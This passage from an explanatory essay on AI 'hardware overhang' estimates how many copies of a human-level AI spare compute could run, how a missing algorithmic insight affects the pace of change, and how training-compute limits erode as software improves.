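| Computing power per dollar | 1.32 times | 20 |
| Compute used to run AI | 2.5 times | 6 |
| The same, with software three times as efficient each year | 7.5 times | 3 |

If recent trends held, the early case would take about three years to reach the point where the late case begins. That would be enough time to study the first copies and perhaps pass some laws, but the change would still be much faster than the gradual one Sandberg described.

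### Busy chips and spare capacity

Step 3 assumes that hardware piles up while the software is missing, which does not describe AI companies today. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers have built larger models as soon as they could afford to train and run them, and that people have generally used new computing hardware fully. Much of the spending on AI chips also depends on software that already works. If software progress stopped for twenty years, investors would probably spend less, and the overhang would grow mainly through cheaper chips.

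Chips already in use can switch to other work, though. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's AI hardware could do at most 10²² FLOP per second. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ for one brain, that would be enough to run ten million minds. No company could rent all of it, but running a human-level AI might well earn more than the chips' previous work did.

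Training frees a lot of capacity too. A developer that has just finished training a model can use the same machines to run it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips needed to train a leading model can run "millions" of copies. Karnofsky, whom *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes, expected the compute that creates the first human-level AI to be enough for several hundred million copies for a year each. The number comes from a simple division:

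copies for a year = training compute / (FLOP per second for one copy × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds)

Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could run about 16,000 copies of a mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a year. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies would require either a training run of about 10³¹ FLOP or a mind that needs much less compute to run. Even 16,000 copies would be a large research staff, and they would be available even if hardware had been the limit all along. Step 2 leaves this out because it assumes that a machine able to run an AI is also large enough to create it.

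Models that reason at length reduce the surplus. If a model needs a hundred times more compute for each task, its developer can run 1% as many copies at once, or 160 in this example. Forethought suggests that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers time to study the systems before they spread. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also expects fewer copies and a higher initial price.

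Sandberg's two cases are the ends of a range. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this range with a ratio called physical headroom, which is the compute available when the software reaches human level divided by the compute needed to run it. With a headroom of 8, hardware delays neither human-level AI nor superintelligence. With 2, it delays only superintelligence, and with 0.75 it delays both. These thresholds depend on values chosen for illustration, but they suggest that the overhang need not be enormous to matter. At the example's price trend, headroom reaches 8 if the software arrives seven and a half years after there is enough hardware to run it.

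### Why a breakthrough might arrive slowly

An overhang produces a sudden change only if the new software can use the spare hardware straight away, but the first version of a new method usually works badly. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers took many years to learn how to scale transformers well, and a method that depends on scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small tests. Its inventors might need several large training runs to find out how well it works. In the meantime, other people would probably build weaker versions and start using up the overhang.

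If hardware is ready before the software, early versions with only some of the software make the change less abrupt when the missing software comes in many pieces, as recent additions to language models have. They help less if everything depends on one idea, because versions built without it may be almost useless.

The transformer gives some sense of how much a delay could matter. Its estimated advantage over the LSTM was about 350-fold at 2023 compute budgets, and much smaller at the budgets of 2017, when it was introduced. If nobody had thought of it until 2023, a developer switching from LSTMs with a 2023 budget would have made a bigger jump than developers did in 2017. But developers probably wouldn't have paid for such large training runs if they only had LSTMs.

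A late transition could still be smooth if chips stopped getting cheaper, if a human-level mind needed far more compute than Carlsmith estimated, or if the software arrived gradually. Sandberg's argument is strongest if the software depends on a single missing insight and chips keep getting cheaper for a long time before someone finds it.

### Unused hardware and unused algorithms

Developers might instead have an overhang of algorithms, meaning they already know methods that would produce superintelligence on a large enough machine. New hardware would then trigger the arrival of superintelligence.

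lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, used the name for the opposite situation, in which the hardware is sufficient and an insight is missing. This pseudonymous blogger thought that people had enough data and computing power but did not know how mammalian brains learn, and that the core algorithm might fit in a handful of scientific papers. lsusr gave a better than even chance that, once the algorithm was public, a start-up with venture capital could build a superintelligence on ordinary chips. If the algorithm needed much more hardware, governments might be able to restrict it as they restrict nuclear weapons.

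lsusr admitted that the belief in a short algorithm was "just gut instinct". Thorstad has a more general complaint about such claims. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains, he doubts that suggesting we are one insight away from an intelligence explosion provides any evidence for one. The overhang argument has the same limit, since it describes what would happen after a breakthrough and gives no reason to expect the breakthrough itself. If Byrnes is right that a human-level mind needs only a gaming card, the overhang is already huge, but that is a large "if".

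In the comments on lsusr's post, Donald Hobson argued that superintelligence could probably come from either better algorithms on existing hardware or existing algorithms on more hardware. For the second route, he suggested a model like GPT-3 but a hundred times larger, reinforcement learning at a similar scale, simulated evolution, and AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every program that could explain its observations, and no computer can run it exactly.

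GPT-3 scaled up a hundredfold was the only practical candidate, and Hobson said only that it was "possibly" enough. If he meant a hundred times the compute, developers have gone well past that without reaching superintelligence. Rerunning evolution is more likely to work in principle, since evolution has produced intelligence once, but Cotra estimates that it would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is far out of reach. An overhang of algorithms therefore probably exists if the machine can be any size. The old disagreement about scaling is over whether one exists for machines that somebody might build in the next decade.

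### What a chip trend can still forecast

If software is the limit, the price of chips can't predict when human-level AI will arrive. It gives at most the earliest possible date, because the AI needs a machine to run on but could arrive any number of years after that machine exists.

Even the lower bound on when human-level AI will arrive is uncertain. Calculating it requires knowing the least compute that any human-level program could run on, but Carlsmith estimated only how much is probably enough. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before cheap chips reach his figure.

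The wait after that is even harder to forecast. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance of finding the missing idea each year once the hardware is sufficient. The last column of this table uses the same price trend as the example above.

| Years after the hardware is ready | Chance that the idea has arrived | Computing for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.7 times |
| 13.5 | 50% | 42 times |
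| 45 | 90% | 262,000 times |

The 5% is invented, but if the chance is the same every year, forty years of failure would leave next year's odds unchanged while the possible jump kept growing. People would probably take those failures as a sign that success was unlikely and stop preparing. Sandberg worried about this, noting that people have little incentive to maintain protections against something that seems unlikely.

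He suggested building institutions that could limit an arms race, and perhaps deliberately slowing Moore's law, though he wondered who would want to. Bostrom also thought faster hardware progress was probably bad on balance. According to *Superintelligence 27*, one reason was that developers could succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they had built. Another was that small projects, which may care less about safety, would have a better chance.

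*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the same concern about small projects but considers nearly the opposite remedy. Large, well-funded teams could spend heavily on hardware, so that one of them builds the first superintelligence as soon as anyone can afford to. The essay also notes that this might speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe. Both proposals would shrink the overhang, the first by slowing chip development and the second by using the available chips sooner.

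### Limits on training compute

Some people want governments to limit the size of training runs. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Barnett describes an international version that would also gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Such limits are attractive because chips are easier to find and count than ideas, but the limits become less effective as better software reduces the compute needed for a given ability.

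Barnett's range for this reduction is a factor of 3 to 60 per year. The table shows when a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take less.

| Training compute needed | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years | 7 months |
| 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (one RTX 4090 running for a year) | 12 years | 3 years |

By the last row, enforcement would be nearly hopeless. The 60-fold rate is probably too fast for this purpose, because it includes savings from distilling larger models. *Keep the Future Human* would also count the larger model's training compute. That would close the loophole in principle, but it would not stop someone who already had a copy of the larger model.

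A developer can also keep training small and use more compute when running the model. By Forethought's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would then perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Many current techniques stop helping before inference compute is scaled up that far, and running a model this way takes enough chips that inspectors might notice.

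Barnett therefore thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research too, to hold progress back for more than a few months. He notes that fairly few people can advance the leading methods, so inspectors could interview them regularly. These interviews would stop working once AI systems could do the research. Governments would also have to act before anyone trained a dangerous model, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted.

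A training limit could also create an overhang. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued for five years under a limit, there would be nearly 400 times as many chips when the limit ended or somebody broke it. Investment would probably slow under a limit, but the potential overhang is still a good reason to track chip production as well as training, as Barnett proposes.

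### If better methods need large machines

Limits on compute would stay effective longer if most algorithmic progress depends on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If the next big invention scaled the same way, a developer held to 10²⁴ FLOP would get about an eighth of the advantage available at 10²⁷.

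However, an eighth of a large advantage can still be large, and researchers who could use only small machines would look for methods that suit those machines. Fogelson and colleagues argue that developers with fixed budgets would eventually catch up, even if progress depends on scale, as long as some improvements reach everyone. Companies that kept their methods secret could delay that considerably.

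The size of the effect matters a great deal for policy, but it is largely unmeasured. The estimate of 20-fold progress over a decade for small models comes from runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the proposed 10²⁷ limit, so it is weak evidence of how quickly that limit would erode. To find out, researchers would have to compare old and new methods at several budgets close to the limit, and those experiments would be among the most expensive anyone could run.
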